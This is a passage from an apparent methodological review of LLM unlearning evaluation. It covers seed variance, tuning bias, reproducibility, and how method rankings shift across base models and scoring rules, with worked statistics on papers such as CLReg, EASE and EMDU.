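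If 27 settings were equally good and the seed standard deviation were 0.05 (an invented figure), the best score would be 0.10 too high on average. Real settings differ in quality, so some of the improvement from tuning is genuine and the bias is usually smaller. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the bias, because those runs played no part in the choice.

The biases from picking each method's best trial roughly cancel when both methods get the same number of trials and are about equally noisy. But if the baseline gets one run at default settings and the new method gets the best of seven, the new method leads by 0.07 on average even when the two are equally good. The comparison also leaves out any real improvement that tuning would have given the baseline.

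Recent papers treat their baselines in quite different ways:

- *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) uses the TOFU paper's recommended settings for all baselines on TOFU, but tunes a parameter of its own method on forget01. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, it is more careful. The baselines have the best settings from an earlier paper, and the search for the new method uses three held-out people.
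- *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reruns GradDiff, NPO and RMU in OpenUnlearning at default settings. OpenUnlearning's maintainers say that careful tuning can significantly improve RMU, and that the default results are only for checking reproducibility.
- *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) copies its TOFU baselines from the SimNPO paper and compares them with a single run of its own method. Any difference in code or hardware between the two papers becomes part of the reported gain.

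Block and colleagues tuned both their own method and the baselines using seeds 1 and 2. If those are the first two of their five reported runs on forget10, we can look for selection bias by comparing them with the other three. Mean forget quality was higher in the first two runs for T3-Unlearning (0.76 versus 0.61) and NPO (0.23 versus 0.16), but lower for SimNPO (0.49 versus 0.57). With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance.

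Tuning every method doesn't make a comparison reliable either. Yang and colleagues gave each method seven tuning runs on forget10. With Llama-3.2-3B, the best GradDiff run scored 5.64 on their combined scale of 0 to 10, barely above the target model's 5.57. They then took two GradDiff runs that differed only in their seeds and mixed their weights with the target's. The mixture scored 7.78, so the seven tuning runs had achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. A new method could beat the tuned GradDiff by a point and still score below this mixture.

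Their search tests six to eight mixtures and keeps the best. On the metric that guides the search, the result can't be worse than either of the two unlearned models, even if the idea is poor. The final score uses a different but closely related metric. GradDiff's gain is clearly too large to be a product of selection. BS-T, the strongest baseline on that model, improved only from 8.39 to 8.45, and judging that gain would require the spread across seeds.

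Yang and colleagues also explain why tuning takes so many trials. The training loss falls steadily while the test scores first improve and then get worse, so the loss doesn't show when to stop. Good settings for one model or dataset often fail on another. For example, Qwen models forgot too much at settings that suited Llama. One NPO run on Llama-3.2-1B took about 20 minutes, while measuring extraction strength afterward took three seconds. Running baselines at default settings saves most of that time.

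### Tuning against a retrained reference

Block and colleagues picked the settings with the highest forget quality because they reasoned that tuning for utility could return the original model. But measuring forget quality requires a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten, and a company that had one could deploy it instead of using unlearning.

Dorna and colleagues left their privacy scores out of tuning because all of them need the retrained reference. They do allow tuning on the forget set itself. In ordinary machine learning that would count as tuning on the test data, but in unlearning the developer knows which examples to remove and can check them before releasing the model. The tuning is therefore realistic, although the best of 27 noisy trials will still tend to overstate how well the method works.

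Tuning with the reference can still show how well a method could do under ideal conditions. But the search may fit one particular reference, with its own training seed, and the final score may then use that same reference. Tuning for forget quality alone can also select a broken model, which may explain the RMU models with good forget quality and zero utility in Block and colleagues' results.

### Attempts to reproduce published results

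Few researchers have tried to reproduce published results on LLM unlearning, and no study seems to have rerun a full table of methods with new seeds for both training and unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues based their search-ranking experiment on an earlier reproducibility study, but that study was about unlearning in ranking models. Reproducibility work now gets more recognition than it used to. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, became an official conference track in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*.

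For LLMs, the evidence comes mostly from partial reruns made for other purposes. OpenUnlearning's MUSE runs, for example, matched the original results for GradDiff but not for NPO. OpenUnlearning also trained new target models for TOFU, partly because users had trouble with the originals. On forget10 with Llama-2-7B, the target model's forget quality was 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁹ in the TOFU paper and 4.35 × 10⁻²⁵ in OpenUnlearning. These scores differ by more than five orders of magnitude, but the distances they are computed from are similar, at 0.33 and 0.37. The test easily detects both distances, so the main finding holds up.

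*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning* could not fully repeat the original WMDP procedure because part of the training text isn't public. It instead applied unlearning directly to the benchmark's question-answer pairs and used MMLU's auxiliary training questions as the retain set. Its RMU baseline uses the same algorithm as the WMDP paper's but on a different task, so a different score wouldn't be a failed reproduction.

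*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and LLMU, the two LLM-specific methods that the WMDP team had studied. It left out one part of LLMU's loss because its data wasn't in question-and-answer form. After further training on general web text, the unlearned models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing on the biology questions. RMU's models still scored lower than LLMU's on both Zephyr (59.9% against 64.7%) and Llama (69.5% against 71.3%).

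Doshi and Stickland also describe training with both methods as highly stochastic. Performance varied significantly between checkpoints (saved copies of the model) even with the same hyperparameters, and they warn that saving checkpoints more often might have changed their results. The 1.8-point gap on Llama is therefore weak evidence that RMU resists further training better than LLMU. An unlucky checkpoint is much less likely to explain the return of the biology knowledge, because it happened with both methods and both models.

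## Whether method rankings hold when the model or scoring rule changes

Noisy scores can still give the right ranking if the gaps between methods are large enough. An early test came from the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, which nearly 1,200 teams entered in late 2023. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) scored the leading entries in several ways and found that the ranking mostly held.

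### The 2023 competition

The teams had to make an age classifier forget some of the people in its training photographs, who made up about 2% of the data. The organizers followed the formal definition of unlearning closely, comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded every model's confidence in the correct age group and looked for the cutoff, or pair of cutoffs, that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones. If a cutoff misclassifies a share a of one group and a share b of the other, the estimate is

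ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − a)/b) and ln((1 − δ − b)/a).

With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a negligible δ, the two ratios are 4.5 and 8, so ε is ln 8, or about 2.1. A photograph's points halved with each extra 0.5 of ε, and the forgetting score was the average of these points over all forgotten photographs. The organizers then multiplied this score by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to a retrained model's, once for retained photographs and once for test photographs.

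To save computation, the organizers trained only one starting model, ran each entry on it 512 times, and compared the results with 512 retrained models. The later analysis covered seven of the top eight entries (the team couldn't reproduce the fifth-placed one). In its most thorough version, every unlearning run had its own starting model, and the team repeated the whole evaluation 20 times with 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models. Versions that saved computation by reusing some of the models ranked the entries in the same order.

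The exception was the version with a single starting model, which was used to decide the prizes. It scored forgetting too low for Fanchuan, an entry that adds no noise of its own. Fanchuan's 512 outputs from one starting model were probably much more alike than 512 retrained models, which would make the two groups easy to tell apart. Lanyon and colleagues have since measured how strongly the starting model affects some image-unlearning methods.

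All these versions estimate the same score on the same data, and the order was less stable when the score or the data changed. An entry called Sebastian had the best forgetting score but lost much of its lead once the score also included accuracy, probably because it resets 99% of the weights in most layers. Triantafillou and colleagues also tried up to 27 settings per method on a second dataset, of handwritten characters. They found no good setting for Fanchuan, while Random Label, an older method, beat some of the leading entries. They caution that more tuning could change that order.

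The competition used one small image classifier, so it couldn't show whether a ranking carries over to another model. Later work on language models tested this and also compared scoring rules, and the results were less reassuring.

### One set of scores, three rankings

Dorna and colleagues ranked their eight tuned methods by the harmonic mean of their memorization, privacy and utility scores. They took this rule from a 2025 unlearning challenge at SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions. The last two columns below are calculated from the same three scores and show the results under two other rules. Ranks are in brackets where the rounded scores are precise enough to determine them.

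| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean, as published | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.65 (1) | 0.48 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (4) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.51 (7) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 (3) | 0.76 (2) |
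| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 (8) | 0.15 (8) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.68 (4) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.70 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.59 (2) | 0.87 (1) |

(AltPO is Mekala and colleagues' method of training on alternative answers, and IdkDPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.)

GradDiff ranks last under the published scoring rule, second under the ordinary mean, and first when privacy is excluded from the score. SimNPO drops to sixth when privacy is excluded, as Dorna and colleagues did for tuning. They warn that different ranking schemes can produce very different orders.

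The harmonic mean of three scores is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For NPO, that is

3 ÷ (1/0.52 + 1/0.06 + 1/0.99) = 3 ÷ (1.92 + 16.67 + 1.01) = 0.15.

Privacy contributes 85% of the sum in the brackets, so doubling the privacy score to 0.12 would raise the result to 0.27, while a perfect memorization score would raise it only to 0.16. The order in the lower half of the table therefore depends mostly on small differences in privacy, the least robust of the three scores under quantization.

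SimNPO's narrow lead over RMU also depends on privacy. If SimNPO's privacy score were 0.60 instead of 0.63, RMU would be ahead. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether a new seed would often change the score that much.

None of the three rules is clearly right. An ordinary mean lets good scores elsewhere make up for GradDiff's privacy score of almost zero. Leaving privacy out rewards methods for forgetting more than a retrained model would. The harmonic mean avoids the first problem but only partly avoids the second. It gives the retrained reference a score of just 0.58, because that model's memorization score is 0.31, so a method could in principle outscore the model it is meant to imitate.

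### Six methods on three language models

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, test unlearning in agents, which are language models that work in steps and can call tools. In the part of the benchmark that concerns us here, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B on the personal details of invented people, applied unlearning methods to remove some of those people, and asked the resulting agents about them. A question counts as a leak if the detail appears in any of six kinds of output, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and its final answer. Their summary score is

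K-Score = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change in answers about retained people) × (1 − added failures),

where a failure is a question on which the agent doesn't finish properly. Because the terms multiply, a method can't earn a high score by wrecking the agent.

To find out what makes the K-Score vary, Yu and colleagues ran six methods on all three base models with three seeds each, 54 results in all, and divided up the variance:

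| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Method | 64% |
| Combination of method and base model | 24% |
| Base model | 9% |
| Seeds and everything else | about 3% |

The second row is an interaction. If a method usually scores 0.2 above average and Mistral results are usually 0.1 above average, we would expect that method to score 0.3 above average on Mistral. The interaction measures how far actual scores depart from such predictions. Its 95% interval runs from 22% to 29%, so the effect is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

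Yu and colleagues don't report a separate share of the variance for seeds, but the other shares leave 3%. That figure doesn't include variation between training seeds, because the methods share one target model per base model. It also depends on which methods are in the grid. Suppose three broken methods score 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and three working ones score 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74. More than 99% of the variance then comes from the gap between the two groups. The seed effect could be a tiny share of the total and still be large enough to reorder the three working methods.

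The order of the six methods was similar across base models, with Spearman rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94. A correlation of 0.94 means that only one pair of neighboring methods swapped places, while 0.77 could mean that the first and third methods swapped. Two random orders of six methods would have a correlation of at least 0.77 about 5% of the time.

However, a different method ranked first on each model: UNDIAL on Llama (0.343), RMU on Mistral (0.753) and WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, on Qwen (0.496). The one swap behind the 0.94 must therefore have been between first and second place. The choice of model matters more for picking the best method than for identifying which ones to avoid.

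How the team put the secrets into the weights mattered far less. In a second grid of four methods, they either kept the secrets in a small add-on to the weights or merged that add-on into the model. This choice accounted for 0.1% of the variance, and the same method ranked first both times.

This grid uses a corrected version of UNDIAL. Yu and colleagues found that the OpenUnlearning code for UNDIAL computed a different loss from the published one because it included prompt and padding positions that it should have ignored. If Dorna and colleagues used the same code, they ranked the faulty version of UNDIAL third.

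### Tests chosen in advance

Yu and colleagues chose their statistical tests before running the evaluation. For the main comparison on Llama, they asked the untreated and the treated agent the same 200 questions with each of three seeds, giving 600 pairs of answers. They applied McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both agents leak or neither does. If only the untreated agent leaks in 40 pairs and only the treated agent leaks in 20, the test gives the probability that 60 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 0.01.

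Testing many methods makes some false positives likely, so the team applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction separately for forgotten and retained people. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × its position ÷ m. That result and all those before it count as significant. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. Without the correction, the fourth would be too.

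A statistically significant reduction in leakage can still be too small to matter. When the agent looked up the secrets in a text collection, adding random noise to the model's activations cut leakage from 60.2% to 56.8% (corrected p = 0.02). Yu and colleagues therefore count a reduction as forgetting only if it is significant and at least halves leakage.

This protocol is much stricter than is usual in unlearning papers, but it doesn't test the rankings. Each test compares one method against no treatment, so two methods can both pass without any evidence that one is better. Pooling the questions also treats 600 pairs from three seeds as 600 independent observations, which could make the p-values too small if results vary between seeds.

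### An eligibility gate in place of a single score

The K-Score can still give a high score to a method that leaks very little but damages other knowledge. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored a larger leaderboard of twenty published methods, ranking only the eligible ones by how little they leak. To be eligible, a method must keep at least 80% of the untreated agent's correct answers about retained people and raise the failure rate by no more than 20 percentage points. The agent must also finish properly on more than half of the questions.

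On Llama, the gate changed the top-ranked method from FLAT to ELM. FLAT, which trains the model to refuse, had the highest K-Score (0.763) but kept only 73% of the retained answers. ELM was the only method to pass, although its K-Score (0.300) was the lowest of the four methods that left the Llama agent usable. On Mistral and Qwen, RMU and LoKU stayed in first place.

Six methods passed on Mistral and ten on Qwen. The four that passed on both kept the same order except at the top, as these suppression scores (one minus leakage) show:

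| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.751 | 0.538 |
| ELM | 0.322 | 0.735 |
| MemFlex | 0.305 | 0.237 |
| LLMU | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| Untreated agent | 0.486 | 0.231 |

The last row shows a weakness in the gate, which a method can pass without improving on the untreated agent. On Mistral, every eligible method except RMU leaked more than the agent did before unlearning. On Qwen, MemFlex and LLMU hardly changed leakage, so we can learn little about unlearning from their steady third and fourth places.

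The leaderboard uses one seed, with 200 questions about forgotten people and 200 about retained ones. With 200 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of almost 3 points from the choice of questions alone. ELM kept 83% of the retained answers on Llama, and ULD, another of the twenty methods, kept 81% on Qwen, so either could fail the gate with a different sample of questions.

### Recognizing a broken method

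One seed is enough to show that a particular unlearned model no longer works as an agent, because most of the failures on the leaderboard are clear. Of the 60 combinations of method and base model, 32 failed on at least half of the questions about forgotten or retained people, and 16 of those failed on every question. Only two of the 32 were marginal, both on Llama, where the agent failed on 50.5% of questions even before unlearning.

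Whether an unlearning method breaks the agent can depend on the base model. On Yu and colleagues' leaderboard of twenty methods, eight broke the agent on either Mistral or Qwen but not on both. LoKU ranked first on Qwen but broke the agent on the other two models. These results don't support the conclusion Yu and colleagues draw from their smaller six-method grid, that the same methods work or collapse on every base model.

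SimNPO, which ranks first in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, broke the agent on all three. Yu and colleagues gave most methods the same training budget instead of tuning each one, and they suspect that training on plain questions and answers disrupts the format an agent needs. They present the leaderboard as a test of how methods transfer to agents, so its results don't contradict the original benchmark results. But the TOFU ranking was a poor guide to how methods would perform on agents.

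A method can also break on one run and not on another. For a separate check on rephrased questions, Yu and colleagues retrained some of the methods with the same seed number. On Llama, the original SKU agent had failed 46 percentage points less often than the untreated agent, but the retrained SKU agent failed on every question. Yu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, which an unreported change in settings could have caused. Retraining changed leakage by no more than 0.005 for RMU on Mistral and for LoKU and ELM on Qwen.

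### Ordering the methods that work

Among methods that leave the agent usable, the order can depend on the seed as well as the base model. On Qwen, RMU led WGA by 0.530 to 0.513 on the one-seed leaderboard, but WGA came first in the three-seed grid with 0.496. On Mistral, RMU's one-seed lead over WGA was 0.004, smaller than the 0.027 rise in RMU's score, from 0.726 to 0.753, when the team averaged three seeds.

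Yu and colleagues also measured 36 results twice under matched settings, using methods that act while the agent runs instead of retraining it. The leak rate changed by up to 0.04 and the failure rate by up to 0.11, so they treat single runs that differ by less as indistinguishable. LoKU's lead over ELM on Qwen, 0.753 to 0.735, is well within that margin. RMU's lead on Mistral exceeds it, with the next eligible method, LAW, scoring 0.434.

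## Published gains compared with their spread across seeds

A paper that introduces an unlearning method usually reports that the method outperforms existing ones. The reported gain means little unless it is larger than how much scores vary when only the seed changes. Three method papers from 2026 include enough repeated runs to check this for at least some of their results.

- Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, introduce CLReg, an extra term in the training loss. It pushes the model's internal representations of forget-set text away from those of retained text, and it works as an addition to SimNPO, NPO and other methods.
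- *What Should Remain After Forgetting* introduces EASE, which leaves the target model's weights alone and corrects its output with two small helper models. One helper learns the forget set together with similar retained examples, and EASE subtracts its predictions. The other learns only the similar retained examples, and EASE adds its predictions back. An older method, ULD, uses a single helper and only subtracts.
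- Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, work on masked diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Their method, EMDU, is a revision of an earlier one called MDU.

### What the papers repeat

The table compares these papers with four others from 2025 and 2026. This is a convenience sample that probably overrepresents papers that mention seeds, so it can't show how common each practice is.

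| Paper | Runs per result | What the seed changed | Model size in repeated runs | Baselines rerun too? | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Khanna | 1 in the main tables, 3 for one pair of methods | Unlearning run | 3B | Yes, SimNPO | Standard deviation of paired differences |
| *What Should Remain After Forgetting* | 1 in the main tables, 3 in an appendix | Unlearning run | 7B | Yes, ULD and SimNPO | Standard deviation |
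| Garber and Tirer | 1 in the main tables, 3 in an appendix | Unlearning run | 7B and 8B | No | Standard deviation |
| Block and colleagues | 5 | Unlearning run, presumably | 8B | Yes | None, but all five scores listed |
| Yu and colleagues | 1 on the leaderboard, 3 in a smaller grid | Unlearning run | 7B to 9B | Yes | 95% interval for shares of variance |
| Dorna and colleagues | 1 | Nothing | No repeated runs | No | None |
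| Lanyon and colleagues | 5 | Target model | 1B | Yes, every method | Spread of the five results |

In the first two papers, "training seeds" refers to the training that happens during unlearning. Tang and Khanna start every repeated run from the same public target model. EASE's runs on MUSE also start from the benchmark's published models, and nothing in the paper suggests that the TOFU target changed between runs.

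Tang and Khanna say they report single runs in their main tables because LLM unlearning takes a lot of compute. But in their timings, ten epochs on TOFU took between 130 and 313 seconds on an H100 GPU. Running each of their five base methods once, with and without CLReg, on both model sizes adds up to 67 minutes. Two more seeds would have taken a little over two hours of training, plus evaluation time.

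Some error bars don't measure variation across seeds. *What Should Remain After Forgetting* measures how far each method's truth ratios on TOFU's 5% split are from the retrained reference's. The divergence is 0.016 for EASE (95% interval 0.013 to 0.078) and 0.050 for ULD (0.025 to 0.132). These intervals come from resampling the questions 1,000 times with the models held fixed. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) states that it used one seed and does not present variation from resampled questions as seed variance.

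### How wide an interval three runs give

With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends on each side by

half-width = 4.30 × s/√3 ≈ 2.5 × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. The factor would be 1.96 instead of 4.30 if the true standard deviation were known. Three runs estimate it very poorly, since the true value could be anywhere from about half to six times s. A reader who sees "± 0.01" after a three-run mean should therefore think of an interval of about ± 0.025.

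When two methods have three separate runs each, the half-width for the difference between their means is

2.78 × √((s₁² + s₂²)/3).

The factor is smaller because six runs provide more information, assuming both methods have the same true spread. Both formulas also assume that scores are roughly normally distributed.

### CLReg's gain over SimNPO

Tang and Khanna ran SimNPO with and without CLReg on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-3B and three seeds. Their unlearning score is the harmonic mean of model utility and a forget score, which measures how far the model has moved from the target towards the retrained reference. They report that adding CLReg raised this score by 0.100 ± 0.003.

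They also attacked the unlearned models by retraining them on 40 of the 400 forget-set questions, and tracked how much of the forgotten answers' lost probability returned over 64 training steps. The recovery score is the average over the attack, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means a complete return to the target model's level. CLReg lowered the score by 0.101 ± 0.032.

The paper prints the score from every run, so we can check what the ± stands for.

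| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning score, SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.691 | 0.690 | 0.002 |
| Unlearning score, with CLReg | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.005 |
| Difference | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| Recovery, SimNPO | 0.310 | 0.352 | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.021 |
| Recovery, with CLReg | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.228 | 0.012 |
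| Difference | −0.069 | −0.134 | −0.100 | −0.101 | 0.032 |

In both cases, the ± is the standard deviation of the three paired differences. It is neither a standard error nor a confidence interval. (The paper says the gain is about thirty times the standard deviation "of either arm", but that ratio belongs to the differences. The gain is about 20 times the standard deviation with CLReg and nearly 50 times the one without.)

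With the three-run formula, the interval for the gain in unlearning score is about 0.09 to 0.11, so seed noise can't plausibly explain the gain. The change in recovery is much less certain, with an interval from about −0.18 to −0.02. CLReg probably does slow relearning, but these runs don't show whether the effect is large or slight. If CLReg had no effect, all three differences in recovery would still be negative one time in eight.

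Pairing the runs by seed number helps only if a seed that gives a high value for one version also tends to give a high value for the other. For recovery, seed 1 gave the highest value without CLReg and the lowest with it, which made the differences more variable. Treating the six runs as separate gives a narrower interval, from −0.14 to −0.06. Three pairs are too few to show whether this reversal was chance, so an experimenter should choose between the paired and unpaired formulas before seeing the results.

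The same comparison appears twice more in the paper, with a smaller gain each time. SimNPO's score on Llama-3.2-3B rises from 0.713 to 0.787 in the main table, a gain of 0.073 before rounding. In a test of how many retained examples CLReg needs, it rises from 0.724 to 0.807, a gain of 0.083. Both gains are outside the interval from the three seeds. The main-table runs may have started from a different target model, since Tang and Khanna say that their later analyses restarted every method from the public one. But the 0.724 comes from those later analyses and is still 0.03 above all three seeds, so some other difference in the set-up must have moved the baseline by much more than a new seed does.

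Three seeds for one pair also say little about the other results. Tang and Khanna call the pair representative, but the gain in their rerun of SimNPO was 0.050 for a 1B model and 0.045 for an 8B one, about half as large as for the 3B model. They report that CLReg improves the unlearning score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. Four of those gains are 0.010 or less:

- UNDIAL on the news half of MUSE (0.004)
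- UNDIAL on WMDP's cybersecurity questions (0.008)
- NPO on the news half of MUSE (0.009)
- SimNPO on the books half of MUSE (0.010)

If the spread there is like that of the measured pair, a difference of 0.010 between two single runs could easily be chance. The version with CLReg also had an advantage because it was the best of up to 20 settings, but this can't account for the larger gains. In a test of four variants of the loss on two methods and two models, 14 of the 16 combinations beat the baseline.

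Tang and Khanna use their seed spread well when they test different numbers of retained examples. Scores ranged only from 0.803 to 0.809 as the number went from 1 to 32. They compare this range with the standard deviation across seeds, 0.005, and conclude that the number hardly matters. Without the repeated runs, they might have recommended 4 or 16 examples, which had the highest score.

A repeatable gain can still come partly from garbled answers. At the default strength, CLReg lowers the average coherence of answers about the forgotten authors from 0.868 to 0.585, as rated by a gibberish detector. The forget score goes up when an answer doesn't match the forgotten one, even if the answer is garbled. At a weaker setting, coherence is 0.887 and the gain is still 0.078, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on gibberish.

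### EASE against ULD and SimNPO

Of the three papers, *What Should Remain After Forgetting* reports the most complete set of repeated runs. It includes three runs each of EASE, ULD and SimNPO on all three TOFU splits and both halves of MUSE. Each run used a new data order and, if the method adds weights, new random initial values for them.

The next table applies the formula for separate runs. On TOFU, it compares EASE with whichever of the other two methods had the higher aggregate score. The aggregate here is the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, and excludes privacy. The MUSE scores are percentages. A positive lead means EASE did better by the paper's own metrics.

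| Comparison | EASE | Other method | EASE's lead | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1%, aggregate, against SimNPO | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.032 |
| TOFU 5%, aggregate, against ULD | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.021 |
| TOFU 10%, aggregate, against ULD | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| MUSE news, forgotten knowledge, against ULD | 34.2 | 41.5 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| MUSE news, utility, against SimNPO | 53.1 | 52.2 | 0.9 | 6.2 |
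| MUSE books, utility, against SimNPO | 55.2 | 61.4 | −6.2 | 5.9 |

EASE has the highest mean aggregate score on every TOFU split, but only its lead on the 5% split clearly exceeds the seed spread. Its lead on the 1% split is borderline, partly because the paper reports the means to two decimals. On the 10% split, EASE and ULD are indistinguishable. EASE's advantage in model utility is better supported. It leads ULD by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07 on the three splits, and each lead exceeds its half-width.

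These spreads also help interpret the main table, where EASE has the best aggregate score in five of six settings. If each method has a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.014. Two of EASE's five wins are by 0.02, which chance could easily produce. BS-S leads the sixth setting by 0.01, which is also too small to count as a loss for EASE.

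On the news half of MUSE, SimNPO kept slightly more utility than EASE in the main table (50.10 against 49.85), but EASE was ahead in the three-run means. Neither lead means much with a half-width of 6.2. EASE's advantage over SimNPO in removing knowledge is too large for any plausible seed effect to erase. SimNPO still scores 61.3 on questions about the forgotten articles, compared with 34.2 for EASE and 31.7 for the retrained reference.

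On the books half, EASE's loss of utility relative to SimNPO is just large enough to count as real. EASE also has by far the lowest score on the knowledge it was meant to forget, 6.8 against SimNPO's 32.0, a gap many times the spread across seeds. But the retrained reference scores 30.3, so if the aim is to match retraining, SimNPO is very close and EASE has removed too much.

Some of the printed figures may be unreliable. SimNPO's forget quality on the 10% split has a standard deviation of 0.029 here, against about 0.37 across Block and colleagues' five runs on a different model. On the 1% split, EASE's forget quality is 0.97 ± 0.031. With 40 questions, the highest possible scores are 1.00, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.77, so three runs with a mean of 0.97 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.04. Either the paper computes the score differently or the figure is wrong. SimNPO's word overlap on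 retained questions for the 5% split is 54.2 in the main results but 74.3 ± 4.1 in the repeated runs. Its other scores hardly differ between the two, so this may be a misprint.

### EMDU against MDU

MDU trains the model to make the same predictions about an answer it should forget as a frozen copy of itself that isn't given the question. Garber and Tirer hide the whole answer from the frozen copy, because MDU leaves some of the answer's words visible. They also reverse the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the mismatch. This keeps the training signal strong where the model is almost certain of a word, which is where it has memorized most and where MDU's signal fades to nothing.

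The main tables in the EMDU paper use one seed. EMDU was then run with two more unlearning seeds on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, but none of the baselines were rerun. The paper describes the spread across seeds as small on both TOFU and RWKU, the benchmark about real people, and reports that every EMDU run stayed clearly ahead of MDU's single run.

How much this adds depends on the opponent. These are the single-seed results on TOFU's 10% split, measured by word overlap with the true answers:

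| Model and questions | EMDU | MDU | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, forgotten authors (lower is better) | 0.030 | 0.113 | 0.042 (WGA) |
| LLaDA, retained authors (higher is better) | 0.802 | 0.467 | 0.721 (DPO) |
| Dream, forgotten authors | 0.000 | 0.258 | 0.016 (SimNPO) |
| Dream, retained authors | 0.855 | 0.394 | 0.838 (GradDiff) |

On LLaDA's retained questions, EMDU leads MDU by 0.335. The largest standard deviation for the same kind of score in the EASE runs was about 0.04, so repeated runs of MDU are very unlikely to close the gap. Repeated runs matter more for the last column, where some gaps are below 0.02 and the other methods have only one run. Even there, no other method is close to EMDU on both retained and forgotten questions. For example, GradDiff nearly matches EMDU on Dream's retained authors but still scores 0.717 on the forgotten ones.

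The methods score closer together on RWKU. Garber and Tirer made each model unlearn ten people, one at a time, and averaged the scores, where lower is better. On direct questions about the forgotten people, Dream scores 0.104 with EMDU and 0.106 with DPO, a difference too small to interpret without repeated runs of both. Under adversarial prompts, MDU does better than EMDU on Dream, at 0.123 against 0.149. Because each score averages ten separate unlearning runs, independent seed noise would be about a third of what it is for one person. The average covers only the first ten of the benchmark's 200 people.

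MDU's strength is more in doubt than its seed spread. Garber and Tirer ran the official code with the recommended settings and got different numbers from the published ones. They explain that the released code was incomplete and that MDU's developers had not released their models.

Other evidence does support EMDU's lead. Before unlearning, LLaDA gave the correct word a probability above 0.9 at 92.2% of the positions that Garber and Tirer probed in the answers to be forgotten. After nine epochs of unlearning, this share fell to 35.5% with MDU's direction of the divergence and to 8.5% with the direction reversed and nothing else changed. The difference is large and agrees with the mathematical argument, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it.

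### What a small spread proves

All three sets of repeated runs leave out variation that a user of the method would encounter. As far as the papers show, they keep the target model fixed, so they don't measure variation from the seed used to train it. They also use settings that the experimenters had already chosen on the same benchmark.

EASE's scores can depend heavily on its settings. For the news half of MUSE, its main results give both helper models a weight of 1.3. With a weight of 0.8, the value used for TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the score for forgotten knowledge rises from 32.3 to 40.7. That increase is eight times the standard deviation across seeds and removes nearly all of EASE's lead over ULD. Other settings matter even more. On TOFU's 5% split, EASE picks 40 retained examples similar to the forget set from a pool of 200, and enlarging the pool to 500 lowers the aggregate score from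 0.56 to 0.22. *What Should Remain After Forgetting* also gives scores of 0.64, 0.59 and 0.56 in three different tables for what appears to be the same set-up, although the standard deviation across seeds is 0.010.

The people who ran these tests also developed the methods, and they decided how well to tune the competing ones. SimNPO's results show how much such decisions can differ. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B, its forget quality is 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ in Tang and Khanna's main table, 0.26 in *What Should Remain After Forgetting*, and 0.54 on average over Block and colleagues' five runs. As Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances from the retrained reference, these are roughly 0.18, 0.07 and 0.07. Adding CLReg improves Tang and Khanna's distance to 0.13, about the same as plain SimNPO in the worst of Block and colleagues' runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Block and colleagues tuned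 for forget quality and Tang and Khanna for a broader score. Still, a method can beat its own baseline with every seed and do no better than another paper's version of that baseline.

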